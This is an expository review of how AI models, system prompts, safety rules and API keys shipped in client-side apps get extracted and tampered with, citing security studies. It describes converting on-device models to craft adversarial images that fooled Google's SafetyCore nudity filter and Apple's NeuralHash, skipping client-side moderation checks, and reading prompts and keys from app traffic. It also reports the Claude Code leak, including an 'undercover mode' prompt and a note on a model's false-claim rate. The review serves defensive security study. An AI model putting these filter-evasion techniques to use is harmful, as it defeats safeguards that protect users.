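# AI Models and Prompts Shipped in Client-Side Apps: Reverse Engineering, Tampering and Protection

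## What an AI app ships to its users, and who can read it

A client-side application is software that runs on the user's own phone, computer or browser, outside the developer's control. Many such applications now include parts of an AI system, such as a trained model, the written instructions that steer a chatbot, or the rules that limit what a feature will do. Reverse engineering means figuring out how software works from the files its developer distributed. Tampering means changing the software, its model or its results without permission. A model that took months to train can fit in one file, which anyone holding the device can copy in seconds.

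A photo app might have two AI features. One uses a model on the phone to blur the background behind a person. The other is a chatbot that suggests edits, and its model runs on a cloud provider's server.

The blur feature needs a model file, which stores the model's structure and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. It also needs an inference engine, the library that reads the file and runs the model on new pictures. A camera image rarely has the size and number range the model requires, so the app includes code that resizes the picture and rescales its colours. Other code turns the model's output, a grid of numbers, into a mask around the person. A model that sorts pictures into categories also needs a list of labels, and a language model needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces the model works on. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey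 of attacks and defences for AI on phones, treat the structure, weights, input and output formats, labels and tokenizer as one package. Anyone who copies the whole package has a working model and most of what they need to prepare its inputs.

The chatbot's model never reaches the phone, but other material may. The app has to contain a server address and the code that assembles each request. Some developers also include the system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model ahead of the user's words), rules about which requests to refuse, and an access key, the credential the cloud provider uses to identify whom to bill. A more careful design keeps the prompt and the key on the developer's own server, so the phone never receives them. PreEmptive's *Obfuscation for AI* also lists business rules tied to the model's outputs and the checks that decide whether a user has a valid licence. PreEmptive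 sells tools for disguising code, so it has a reason to make the list long, but it acknowledges that such tools are not the main protection for a model kept entirely on a server.

On Android, all of this arrives in one archive, the APK. A typical APK contains compiled code in .dex files, native libraries in one folder, other data in an assets folder, and a manifest (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025, *LLMAID*). According to *THEMIS* (2025), the developer trains a model in Google's TensorFlow framework or takes one that somebody else trained, converts it to the compact TFLite format, often storing the weights at lower precision to save space, and packs the result into the app. The paper reports that TFLite powered nearly half of all deep-learning apps over the preceding two years.

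### Why developers put models on the device

Developers could avoid much of the trouble by keeping every model on a server, but they ship local models because these respond without a network round trip, work offline, and leave the user's photos or messages on the phone. Local models also save bandwidth and per-request server costs. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) add in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers, that rules in fields such as healthcare and finance often restrict sending data to outside servers. However, local models are smaller, need more maintenance, and use the device's memory and battery.

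Tsiatsikas and colleagues also count local inference as a security gain because it narrows the attack surface to the device itself. That is right for the user, but for the developer it is close to a security loss, since the device is the one place where the developer has no control.

Local models have become large. In June 2026 Apple announced an on-device model with 20 billion parameters (weights), of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The whole model sits in flash storage, and the software loads selected parts into memory for each prompt. Most iPhones lack the memory to run it, as TechSpot reported in *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (2026). In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) watched it run on a Mac and found the 20 billion parameters in a 4.95 GB file, or about two bits per parameter. Simon also found two smaller safety models running beside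 it and a reference in the system log to a list of forbidden output tokens, so safety rules ship to the user's machine too.

An app that uses Apple's model calls a system service instead of loading a model file itself, so its developer ships only the prompt and the code around it. Independent developers who want to choose their own model have to deliver gigabytes themselves. *Less Is More* (2026), a case study of one mobile app, reports that the app's premium tier used Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a 2,583 MB model for phones with at least 8 GB of memory, and that the developers rejected two candidates of 3,650 and 3,910 MB as too large without downloading them. Google gives Gemma's weights away, so a thief gains nothing from that file. The developer's own work in such an app is the prompts, any retraining, and the surrounding code.

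### The attacker who owns the device

In a familiar kind of computer attack, an outsider targets a server. The outsider sees only what the server sends back and has to find a flaw to get any further. The operator can log the requests, block the account and fix the flaw overnight.

Client-side software faces what researchers call the man-at-the-end attacker, a person with full control of a device on which the app runs. Quarkslab's *Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild* describes this attacker as having the compiled app, a phone or emulator with full administrative rights, unlimited time, and all the standard analysis tools. They don't need to break a cipher or find a bug, because they can run the app, pause it at the right moment and read what is in memory. The paper admits that determined attackers with enough time will eventually succeed and that protection only delays them,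 which is more credible because Quarkslab sells software protection.

Static analysis tools examine an app's files without running them, for instance by unpacking the archive and searching it for text. Dynamic analysis tools examine the app while it runs, by pausing it in a debugger, tracing its calls or reading its memory. Much dynamic analysis relies on instrumentation, which is inserting one's own code into the running app to observe or change what it does. Simon's study of Apple's model was a very mild case of dynamic analysis. Because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, Simon opened no model file, attached no debugger, and recorded only file reads, log entries, memory and power use, and the model's public behaviour. From these records, Simon worked out the layout of the system and matched its tokenizer to the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3.

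Attackers have full control of their own phones but not of other people's, and Huang and colleagues use this difference to separate realistic attacks from doubtful ones. It is practical for an attacker to extract or alter the model in their own installation. It is much harder to control what a stranger points a camera at or to observe the app while it runs on that stranger's phone. To harm other users, an attacker usually has to get a changed copy of the app onto those users' devices.

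### Four things an attacker may want

Copying the model is the most straightforward of these. A rival could copy the blur model from the photo app into a competing product and avoid paying for the data and training.

Somebody else may study the same file to fool the model. Suppose the photo app also has a local filter that blocks indecent pictures. Someone with the weights can compute small changes that make the filter allow a picture it would otherwise block, and can test them thousands of times without the developer noticing. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

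A third kind of attacker changes the app's behaviour. They may edit the model's weights, replace the model, or alter the code that acts on its output, for example so that the app ignores the output of a filter. The worst case is a backdoor, where the model works normally until a particular pattern appears in the input and then produces the output the attacker chose.

The last aim is to use a paid service for free. The attacker removes the check that a user has paid, or extracts the access key from the app and uses it to send their own requests to the cloud model at the developer's expense.

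Academic work on AI security concentrates on the model, and none of the five attack families in the survey by Huang and colleagues covers unpaid use. Quarkslab, which comes from ordinary app security, treats unpaid use as a major threat, and its main examples include removed licence checks and stolen service keys. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attack papers they reviewed concern intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but no defence paper did. The defences so far have mostly served owners, who lose money when a model is copied, rather than users, who may well be hurt when a model is fooled.

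### What compiled code keeps

A model file is data, so compiling the app doesn't change it. The compiler does translate the source code around the model into machine instructions. A decompiler works backwards from those instructions to code a person can read, and how much of the original it recovers depends heavily on the programming language.

Programs for .NET, Microsoft's platform for C# and related languages, keep much of the information in their source code. The compiler produces an intermediate language, which the user's machine later turns into processor instructions. Microsoft's *Metadata and Self-Describing Components* explains that the file also holds metadata describing every type and member in the program by name, because other components need those names to work with it. Razin's *.NET Decompilers Explained* lists what the free decompiler ILSpy recovers from an unprotected release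 build: every class and method name, every method body as C#, every text string and the full map of which method calls which. Razin makes a commercial obfuscator, a tool that rewrites programs to be harder to understand, and calls the differences from the original cosmetic. Microsoft's *Generate source code from .NET assemblies while debugging* mostly supports this. Visual Studio itself includes ILSpy's engine, and decompiling usually loses comments, spacing and the names of local variables. Microsoft adds that methods written in the async style may be recovered incompletely or not at all. C# programs commonly use that style to wait for a reply from the network, so this could affect the method that calls the chatbot.

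Java code is similarly compiled to an intermediate form, called bytecode. Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2020), in *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation*, give an example of information lost in compilation. A method in a public library builds an error message from text and a named constant, RADIX, whose value is 16. The compiler assembles the message in advance, so the bytecode contains the finished text with "16" in it and no sign that a constant was used. The method's name and the wording of the message remain.

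The same researchers ran eight decompilers over 2,041 Java classes. The best one produced code that recompiled for 84% of the classes and passed the original tests for 78%. None of the eight correctly decompiled 157 of the classes. Most attackers don't need code that compiles or passes tests, though. Someone looking for a prompt, or for the score above which a filter blocks a picture, only has to read the code.

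Android apps written in Java or Kotlin are compiled to DEX, a bytecode that Google designed for phones. Free tools turn it back into readable Java. The names that remain in the code can show that an app uses AI, as with a package name ending in "ml.vision.objects". Liu and colleagues extracted package names, function names and web addresses from Android apps and asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo which ones related to AI. On a sample of 382 known AI apps, precision and recall both exceeded 90%.

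JavaScript needs no decompiler, since the browser receives the program as text. Developers usually run it through a minifier, which strips comments and whitespace and shortens local names so that the page loads faster. Any code formatter can restore the line breaks and indentation.

WebAssembly is a low-level format that lets browsers run programs written in languages such as C, C++ and Rust at close to full speed. It is harder to understand. Wu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Same Code?*, compiled a short C program and ran a decompiler on the result. The function names had become f1 and f2, a pointer to text had become a plain integer, and a standard text-copying routine appeared as dozens of lines with nothing to identify it. In another test, the compiler replaced a loop that added up the numbers from 1 to n with an equivalent formula, and the decompiler printed the formula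 without its brackets, which changes the answer.

Native machine code, the instructions for a particular processor, also lacks most names and types. Its decompilers are more mature than those for WebAssembly, and Wu and colleagues used them as the standard of comparison. Text also survives compilation to native code. Liu and colleagues used two ordinary inspection tools to extract web service addresses from Android's native libraries.

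The table assumes a release build to which the developer has added no protection.

| What ships | What a decompiler recovers | What is usually gone |
|---|---|---|
| .NET intermediate language | C# close to the original, with class, method and parameter names and text strings | Comments, layout, local variable names |
| Java bytecode | Java, usually correct, with class and method names and text strings | Comments, some loop structure, named constants, some local names |
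| Android DEX | Readable Java, with class and method names and text strings | Much the same as for Java |
| JavaScript | No decompiler needed: the program text itself | After minifying, comments and meaningful local names |
| WebAssembly | C-like code, sometimes wrong, and text strings | Most types, many function names |
| Native machine code | Approximate C, text strings, names of outside functions it calls | Most types, local names, often internal function names |

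Text strings come back in every row, and a system prompt is a text string.

Developers who want to hide or guard these files start with hashing, encryption and signing. Hashing turns a file of any size into a short value, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different value, so comparing hashes shows whether a file is still the original. Encryption is the only one of the three that hides a file's contents, scrambling them so that only someone with the key can read them. To sign a file, the developer produces a signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Android requires a signature on every app, and an attacker who changes an app has to sign it again with their own key, so the altered copy no longer carries the developer's signature.

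## Copying the model file out of an app, and what a copy allows

A model is easier to copy than the decision logic of an ordinary program, because nearly everything specific to the model sits in one data file. The file specifies the mathematical operations to apply, and the inference engine supplies the processor instructions for them. The engine uses the same code to run many unrelated models, whereas an attacker studying an ordinary program has to work through code its developer wrote for that program alone.

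Few developers write their own engine. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) attributes this to the effort of tuning every operation to every common kind of processor. Developers instead take an existing engine and build their models from its fixed set of operations. Most of these engines are open source. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) listed 21 frameworks for building or running models, and 16 of them had public source code. An attacker can look up how the engine reads a file, or load the file into their own copy of the engine.

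### Where the file sits

A .NET or Java developer can embed the model in the compiled program as a resource or leave it as a separate file in the installation folder. Java programs usually ship as JAR files, which are a kind of ZIP archive, so ordinary unzipping software can extract an embedded model. In a browser, the page's script downloads the model from a web address. The developer tools list that download, and the browser may cache the file for the next visit.

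On Android, the model is usually in the assets folder, or the app downloads it after installation. Xu and colleagues examined 211 Android apps that used deep learning in 2018 and extracted 176 models from 71 of them. They suspected that the other apps hid their models well or downloaded them while running. Downloading a model later keeps it out of the app's archive, but if the app then saves the file, it is stored on the phone like any other.

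Renaming a model file does little to hide it, because most formats contain a recognisable marker. A TFLite file has the letters TFL3 near its start. ExecuTorch, a format for running PyTorch models on phones, has a similar marker beginning with ET, and the older TorchScript format is a ZIP archive with a predictable set of folders. Anyone who has unpacked an app can search every file for these markers.

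Apple's compiled models have an undocumented layout, which slows attackers somewhat. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Apple ships inside its operating systems for jobs such as sorting text messages. They collected 1,137 model files and fragments, mostly from system images that anyone can download, and counted 368 with readable weights. That count is a little lenient because it rests on whether sampled data look like plausible decimal numbers, and 43 of the 281 blocks of weights passed only on samples in which every number was the same. More importantly, the researchers wrote a converter that turned 155 compiled models into a form that Apple's free developer tools can load and run.

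A developer can compile the model into machine code so that the app contains no standard model file. This makes the model harder to copy, but researchers have built decompilers for such code. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes one, REDLC, which identifies the operation behind each stretch of code and rebuilds a trainable model. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents another. Encryption also hides the markers, but only until the app decrypts the model to use it.

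### Running the copy in another app

Reuse is the easiest thing to do with a copied model. A rival developer loads the file into the same engine and works out the inputs and outputs from the other files shipped with the model. For example, Agyemang and colleagues found a settings file alongside Apple's spam filter for US English that gives the score, 0.85, above which the filter labels a message as promotional.

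When the steps that prepare a model's inputs exist only in the app's code, software can often recover them too. Huang and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that traces which parts of an app feed the model and runs them together with it. According to *NeuroDeX*, DeMistify successfully ran about 83% of the models it was tried on.

It's much less clear how often companies steal models this way. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, extracted 267 TFLite models from Android apps and compared them. Of these, 182 belonged to Google's freely available Mobile Vision framework, so a thief would have gained nothing by copying them. Among the rest, they found seven pairs of identical models in different apps. They could not tell whether both developers had started from the same public model or one had copied the other's.

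### Google's image filter

The most complete public account of what an attacker can do with a copied model is a study of SafetyCore, an Android system service that classifies images for other apps. Google introduced it in November 2024, and at the time of the study only Google Messages used it. When the model detects nudity in a picture, Messages blurs it and shows a warning. Guyomard and the study's two other researchers work for Skyld, a company that sells protection for on-device models, so they had a commercial interest in an alarming result.

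They found a file with the TFL3 marker among those SafetyCore had downloaded to a Pixel 6 running Android 15. They didn't have to decrypt anything or watch the service run.

The file came without a description of its task, so they inferred it from the model's structure. The input had the shape 1×224×224×3, which fits one image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Some connections carried data past a layer unchanged, as in ResNet, a common design for image classifiers. The model output four numbers, each squeezed separately into the range from 0 to 1 by a function called a sigmoid. Designers use this function when a model has to answer several yes-or-no questions about the same picture instead of choosing one category.

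The researchers then gave the model explicit and harmless pictures. Explicit pictures raised some of the four outputs above 0.5, while harmless ones left all four below 0.5. From this, the researchers concluded that the model checks for several kinds of content at once. They could also guess the loss function, the formula that measured the model's errors during training.

An attacker can use that formula to fool the model. During training, a developer calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. These rates of change are called gradients. An attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates the gradients for the pixels instead, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. TFLite is built only for running models and can't calculate gradients, so the researchers first had to turn the file, whose weights were compressed, back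 into a trainable model.

### Why compressed weights are not protected

The compression is called quantization. It stores each weight as a small whole number, often between −128 and 127, in place of a 32-bit decimal number. The file also holds a scale s and a zero point z, because the engine needs both for its calculations. If q is the stored whole number, the weight w is

w = s(q − z)

If s = 0.02, z = −5 and q = 45, then w = 0.02 × (45 + 5) = 1.00. The developer's original weight may have been 1.007. To store it, the conversion software would have divided 1.007 by 0.02, added −5 to get 45.35, and rounded to 45. Neighbouring whole numbers represent weights 0.02 apart, so the rounding error is at most 0.01 if the original weight was within the range the whole numbers cover (here −2.46 to 2.64).

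The attacker loses even less than that suggests, because the app itself runs on the rounded weights. The copy differs from the developer's original but not from the model on the phone. Agyemang and colleagues classed 262 of Apple's files as quantized and found the compressed weights as easy to interpret as full-size ones.

### Turning a phone model back into a trainable one

For some years researchers worked around the missing gradients. Huang and Chen (2022) pointed out in *Smart App Attack* that Google had retired its tool for converting TFLite models back. But many developers take a public model and retrain its last layers for their own task, and an attacker can identify the public model by comparing its structure and weights with those of the model in the app. In a 2021 study, Huang and colleagues altered pictures to fool the related public model and then tried them on ten apps. They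 counted all ten apps as successfully attacked, although the apps misclassified only 23% of the altered pictures.

Huang and Chen got closer by retraining the related public model to imitate the app's model on one chosen category. Their attack worked on 38 of the 53 apps they tested, including apps for recognising skin cancer and traffic signs. Some attacks failed for mundane reasons. Without a label file, they couldn't tell what the categories were, and for rare subjects, such as prostate cancer, they couldn't find enough pictures.

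Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, made the detour unnecessary for most apps. They searched 173,905 Google Play apps and extracted 244 TFLite models. Existing tools could convert only 16 of these to PyTorch, which can calculate gradients. The other conversions failed mainly because phone models contain decompression steps and special operations that PyTorch doesn't have.

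Their own converter, REOM, deals with each obstacle. It works out the decompressed weights in advance and deletes the decompression step. It replaces phone-only operations with combinations of basic ones. When a developer has invented an operation, REOM looks for a standard one with a similar name and accepts it if the two give nearly the same results on 100 random inputs. REOM converted 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%. All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations that it could not match, so an unusual operation gives some protection, at least against an automatic tool.

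The converted models also closely matched the originals. For nine image classifiers, the converted model's accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the original's. The Skyld researchers used REOM on SafetyCore's model and saw no significant difference between the compressed and converted versions.

### Fooling a model with its own weights

An adversarial example works because a picture contains so many numbers that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the model's score. SafetyCore's model takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. As a simplification, suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and changing it by 1 would shift the model's raw score by 0.0025. An attacker who changes every number by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, and always in the direction that raises the score, raises it by about 1.5. That is enough to move a sigmoid output from 0.32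 to 0.68, across the 0.5 line, with no visible change to the picture. Without the gradients, the attacker wouldn't know which way to change each number, and random changes would mostly cancel out.

Guyomard and colleagues altered three harmless pictures in this way, and the extracted model classified all three as explicit. When the researchers sent them to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred every one and displayed its warning. They report that the same method can also get an explicit picture past the filter, but for ethical reasons they did not show an example. The claim is believable because the two attacks differ only in whether the attacker raises or lowers the score.

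The paper also concludes that an attacker can bypass the filter completely, whatever the picture. Three pictures are too few to establish this, and the paper gives no success rate. The attack also required the altered pictures to keep their exact pixel values. JPEG compression removes part of the added noise, so a messaging service that recompresses images could weaken the attack.

A message filter is an unusually good target in one respect, though, because a stranger can choose the model's input by sending a picture. Most attackers can't control what other people feed into a model.

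Zhou and colleagues measured success rates by altering test images for their nine classifiers, comparing attacks based on the converted copy with attacks based on a retrained public relative. The paper's headline result, a rise from 10% to 89% with changes a hundred times smaller, is for a single model that recognises everyday objects. Changes that small also fooled a plant classifier on 72% of images, but they fooled the classifiers for sign language and plant disease on less than 1%, so how small the changes can be depends on the model. With the largest changes tested, attacks based on the converted copy succeeded at least 96% of the time on all nine models, compared with between 2% and 41% for those based on the public relatives.

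The same attack can force a particular wrong answer, which is harder. For each of the nine models, it succeeded on at most 19% of images with the smallest changes and at least 72% with the largest.

Apple had run into the problem in 2021, when it announced NeuralHash, a system that would run on users' devices and check photos on their way to iCloud against a list of known child abuse images. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which reduces a picture to a short fingerprint. Unlike an ordinary file hash, this fingerprint is meant to stay the same when the picture is resized or slightly edited. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reported that a Reddit user had found the network inside an existing version of iOS and rebuilt it. Apple replied that this version of NeuralHash was not current and that it would not use it.

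In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and tested it on a larger scale. They used the fingerprints of 20,580 dog photos in place of the secret list. They then altered 10,000 unrelated pictures, trying to make each one's 96-bit fingerprint exactly match one on the list, and succeeded with 91%. Some of the altered pictures had visible patches of colour, but many looked almost unchanged. With the real system, someone could have used such pictures to make innocent people look suspicious.

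The Educated Guesswork blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* called the first such pair of pictures unsurprising and argued that it didn't really change the situation. An attacker would also have needed fingerprints from the real list, which Apple planned to put on devices only in encrypted form. Struppek and colleagues answered that someone could collect illegal images and calculate the fingerprints themselves, and that a government might have access to the list anyway.

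### One copy, many devices

An app store normally gives every user the same model, so an attacker can prepare an altered picture on their own phone and expect it to work on everyone else's.

An obvious remedy would be to give each user a slightly different model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. They made several altered versions of the same image classifier and crafted adversarial pictures on one of them. The pictures fooled the other versions 45.51% of the time. An attacker who had the original, unaltered model succeeded 80.03% of the time.

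In the same experiments, pictures made to fool one model still fooled another, trained separately with different settings, about 56% to 70% of the time, depending on how strongly the attacker altered them. Adversarial training, in which the developer shows the model many altered pictures along with the right answers, stopped none of the attacks. It makes a model harder to fool without a copy of it, but here the attacker has the hardened model and can look for its remaining weak spots. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own defence and used classifiers trained on standard research datasets, so the exact percentages may not carry over to commercial apps.

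Agyemang and colleagues found that all 22 uncompiled model files in a version of iPadOS were byte-for-byte identical to those in the matching version of iOS. One of them, Apple's spam filter for Indian English, classified all 20 of the researchers' test messages correctly. Inserting invisible characters between the letters changed its classification of 13 of the messages. The copies from an iPhone system, an iPad system and a virtual test phone all gave the same results.

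That attack needed only a copy of the model to try messages on, not gradients. The researchers measured only the filter's labels and did not check where a real phone would have put the messages.

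## Prompts, access keys and safety rules in client code

System prompts, access keys and lists of forbidden words are all text, and they are harder to hide than a model. The researchers who copied SafetyCore's model had to infer its task from its layers and outputs, but anyone who finds a system prompt can read it, because it is written in ordinary language.

Prompts and keys are hard to hide because the app needs their exact text in readable form when it uses them. An obfuscator can rename a method from `checkLicence` to `a` without changing how the program runs, but rewording a prompt changes what the model receives, and a cloud provider rejects a key with a single wrong character. The developer can encrypt the stored text, but the app has to decrypt it before each use.

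### One prompt from source code to network

Suppose the makers of the photo app write this prompt for their editing chatbot: "Suggest at most three edits. Offer the premium filters first. Never mention other photo apps." They save it in the app's source code, next to the access key for the cloud provider's model. So far, only the company's staff can read that code.

The build then copies both strings into the released app. Anyone who downloads the app can unpack it and search for a likely phrase, such as "Never mention".

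When a user opens the chatbot, the app loads the prompt into memory and joins it to the user's message. Even if the developer encrypted the prompt, anyone who can pause the app or inspect its memory can read it at this point.

The app sends the prompt, the user's message and the key to the model provider. HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic, keeps strangers on the same network from reading the request. But the phone's owner can install their own certificate and route the traffic through a program that decrypts and records each request before passing it on.

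Reading an app's network traffic is especially useful on iPhones, because Apple encrypts the code of App Store apps and unpacking it usually takes a jailbroken phone (one with Apple's restrictions removed). Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Mind your key* by recording the traffic of 444 iPhone apps with language-model features. Fifty-four of the apps sent a working key directly to a provider such as OpenAI, and 28 of those sent their system prompt in the same request.

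Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) studied 181 Android apps by hand in *LM-Scout*. In 24 cases the app itself added the prompt, and the researchers recovered it in 22. The other two ran their models on the phone, so the prompt never crossed the network.

Extra cryptography inside the app gave limited protection. Ibrahim and colleagues found 25 apps that encoded their requests or computed authentication tokens for them. For 11 of these apps, the researchers inserted code that made the app's own functions produce valid tokens for any request they chose, so they didn't have to work out the method themselves.

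Anyone who can read a request can also edit it. One art app relied on a line in its prompt to keep replies under 100 words, and the researchers removed the limit by deleting the prompt. Eight apps checked messages with a separate moderation model. In four of them, the app received the result and controlled whether the message was forwarded, so the researchers skipped the check and sent messages straight to the chatbot.

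### Source maps and the Claude Code leak

Before minifying their JavaScript, developers usually run it through a bundler, which combines many source files into a few. The minifier might then start with this line:

```
function canExport(user) { return user.isPremium; } // remove after launch
```

and produce this one:

```
function a(b){return b.isPremium}
```

Errors in minified code are hard to trace because the whole program may be on one line, so build tools can also produce a source map, a file that links each position in the minified code to a position in the original. The map lists the original file names and can include the full source code. Only the developer needs it, and shipping it with the product undoes the minification.

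On 31 March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly leaked the source code of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and edit software on a user's computer. The Fortune article *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) put the leak at around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. The leak exposed the harness, the software around the model that controls how the model uses other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. It did not include the model's weights.

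Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). VentureBeat (2026) identified the file as a 59.8 MB source map in version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Axios and Noles (2026), in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, report that the map pointed to a downloadable archive of the source code, whereas PiunikaWeb (2026) describes the map itself as enough to rebuild the source. Axios places the archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage.

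Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, had posted the discovery on X with a download link by 4:23 am Eastern time. Within hours, copies appeared across GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

Some of this was already accessible, because minifying code leaves its text strings readable. Axios noted that outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code and that Anthropic had sent a takedown notice in response. The source map added the original names and comments. According to notes found by VentureBeat, version 8 of an unreleased model codenamed Capybara made false claims 29–30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for version 4.

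The source also contained unreleased features. *Inside Claude Code* explains that several were behind switches set to "false" in the published build. Build tools often leave out code that can never run, so studying the ordinary release might not have revealed these features. One of them, Kairos, would keep the agent working in the background and tidy up its stored notes. Another part of the code, "undercover mode", held a prompt, containing the line "Do not blow your cover", for contributing to public software projects without revealing internal information.

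The code showed how Claude Code decides whether to run a command, including more than 2,500 lines that check shell commands. VentureBeat also warned that an attacker could study those checks and design a software project that tricks the agent into running something harmful on a user's computer.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It withdrew the package and sent GitHub a copyright notice. PiunikaWeb reports that GitHub disabled a network of more than 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had claimed that most of them infringed as much as the original repository. Developers then complained that the notice had also affected their copies of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which didn't contain the leak. Anthropic later reduced the request to one repository and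 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which quotes PCMag.

The widely repeated figure of 8,000 copies is therefore probably unreliable, and *Inside Claude Code* puts the number at more than 40,000. The takedown came too late. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other languages, which kept it available. This was Anthropic's second such mistake. Nolan notes that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in February 2025.

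### Apple's prompts and safety files

Anthropic could have shipped Claude Code without the source map. A company whose model runs on the user's device has less choice about what it ships, because the prompt has to be on the device too.

In August 2024 a Reddit user called devanxd2000 found readable text files in the system files of a test version of macOS, containing what looked like prompts for Apple's new AI features. Willison (2024) published two of them in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*. One, for polishing an email reply, set a 50-word limit and included the lines "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." The other seemed to belong to a safety filter for an image generator. It required a verdict of safe or unsafe and listed the unsafe categories, including drugs, gore and weapons. Willison expected the filter to be easy to trick. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions*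 cautioned that the files might not have been the instructions behind the results users saw.

Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists content filtering among the models' safeguards. In July 2025, the GitHub user BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of safety files for these models. Encryption could only delay this, because a Mac must decrypt the files to apply the rules in them.

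The contents were fairly mundane. On the forum Hacker News, trebligdivad noticed that one file had many rules about death alongside others enforcing the correct capitalisation of Apple's brand names. Another commenter observed that the rules didn't seem to include "unalive", slang used to get past filters for talk of death and suicide. A word list becomes much less useful once people can read it, because they can see which words are missing.

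### How many apps give away their keys

An access key is worth more to most attackers than a prompt because they can use it to run services billed to the key's owner. Estimates of how many apps expose a key vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things.

Gao and colleagues replayed the requests they had recorded, with a harmless message in place of the original, and got a working answer in 282 of the 444 iPhone apps (64%). They count all 282 as leaks, which is too broad. In 136 of these apps, the researchers had copied a token that identified their own session to the developer's server. Any app with a login issues something similar, and the owner of a phone can always copy their own. The other 146 apps, a third of the sample, are more serious cases. They include the 54 that sent the provider's key and 92 whose servers answered requests without any credentials.

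Ibrahim and colleagues also built an automatic tool, LM-Scout, and ran it on 2,950 Android apps that seemed from their descriptions to use language models. It gained unrestricted access to the model in 120 of them, about 4%. This is a low estimate because the tool often failed to find the chatbot inside the app. When the researchers did that step by hand for 40 apps, the tool gained access in 18 more.

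*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Exposed keys therefore look much rarer on websites, but most websites have no AI feature, and the scan covered only landing pages. Of the credentials exposed in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the finished bundles, so checking the source code would have missed them. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) attributes such leaks to build tools that insert keys into the files sent to users. It also cites a scan by the security company Intruder that found about 42,000 exposed tokens of all kinds in some 5 million web applications.

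Large counts of exposed secrets can overstate how many credentials work. Demir and colleagues used a scanner that initially flagged about 2 million pieces of text, but fewer than one in a thousand was a working credential. Knutsson reports that the research firm Cybernews found over 815,000 secrets in 156,000 iPhone apps, but we can't tell from that total alone how many an attacker could use.

A key can also become more dangerous after the app ships. Developers long treated one common type of Google key as a low-risk identifier and put it in apps openly. Some of these keys now give access to Gemini, Google's language model. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reports that CloudSEK found 32 such keys in 22 popular Android apps and that Quokka found more than 35,000 similar keys in about 250,000 apps.

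Some of the leaks came from developers following bad examples. All 22 keyboard apps that used the Tappa toolkit exposed a key to its language model, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that developers had often relied on Tappa's sample code, which put the key in the app. Anthropic's Java documentation also told developers to put the key in the code. That may be acceptable on a server, but Android developers were following the same instructions.

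A stolen access key usually harms its owner by running up a bill. The security company Sysdig estimated that stolen access to language models could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, though few small apps would have a spending limit that high. One developer ignored a warning from Ibrahim and colleagues for several months and replied only after attackers had caused financial losses.

Some keys also give access to data. Oversecured, an app security company, found a productivity chatbot that shipped with an OpenAI token and the private key of a Google Cloud service account. A service account is an identity for a company's own programs, and anyone who has its key can access whatever files or databases the company lets those programs use.

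Deleting a key from the next version doesn't stop anyone who already has it from using it. The developer must also revoke it by telling the provider to stop accepting it. According to the University of Vienna, a study of 10,331 Android and iPhone apps found that developers frequently forget to do this. The credentials that Demir and colleagues found on websites had been exposed for an average of 12 months.

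### Moving keys and prompts to a server

The standard remedy is to keep the key and the prompt on the developer's own server. The photo app would then send only the user's message and proof of who is asking. The server would check the proof and the user's remaining allowance, add the prompt, limit the length of the answer and call the provider with the key.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend this design, and their results support it. They studied 68 apps that limited message length. They bypassed the limit in all 63 apps that enforced it only in the text box, but in none of the five that checked it on the server.

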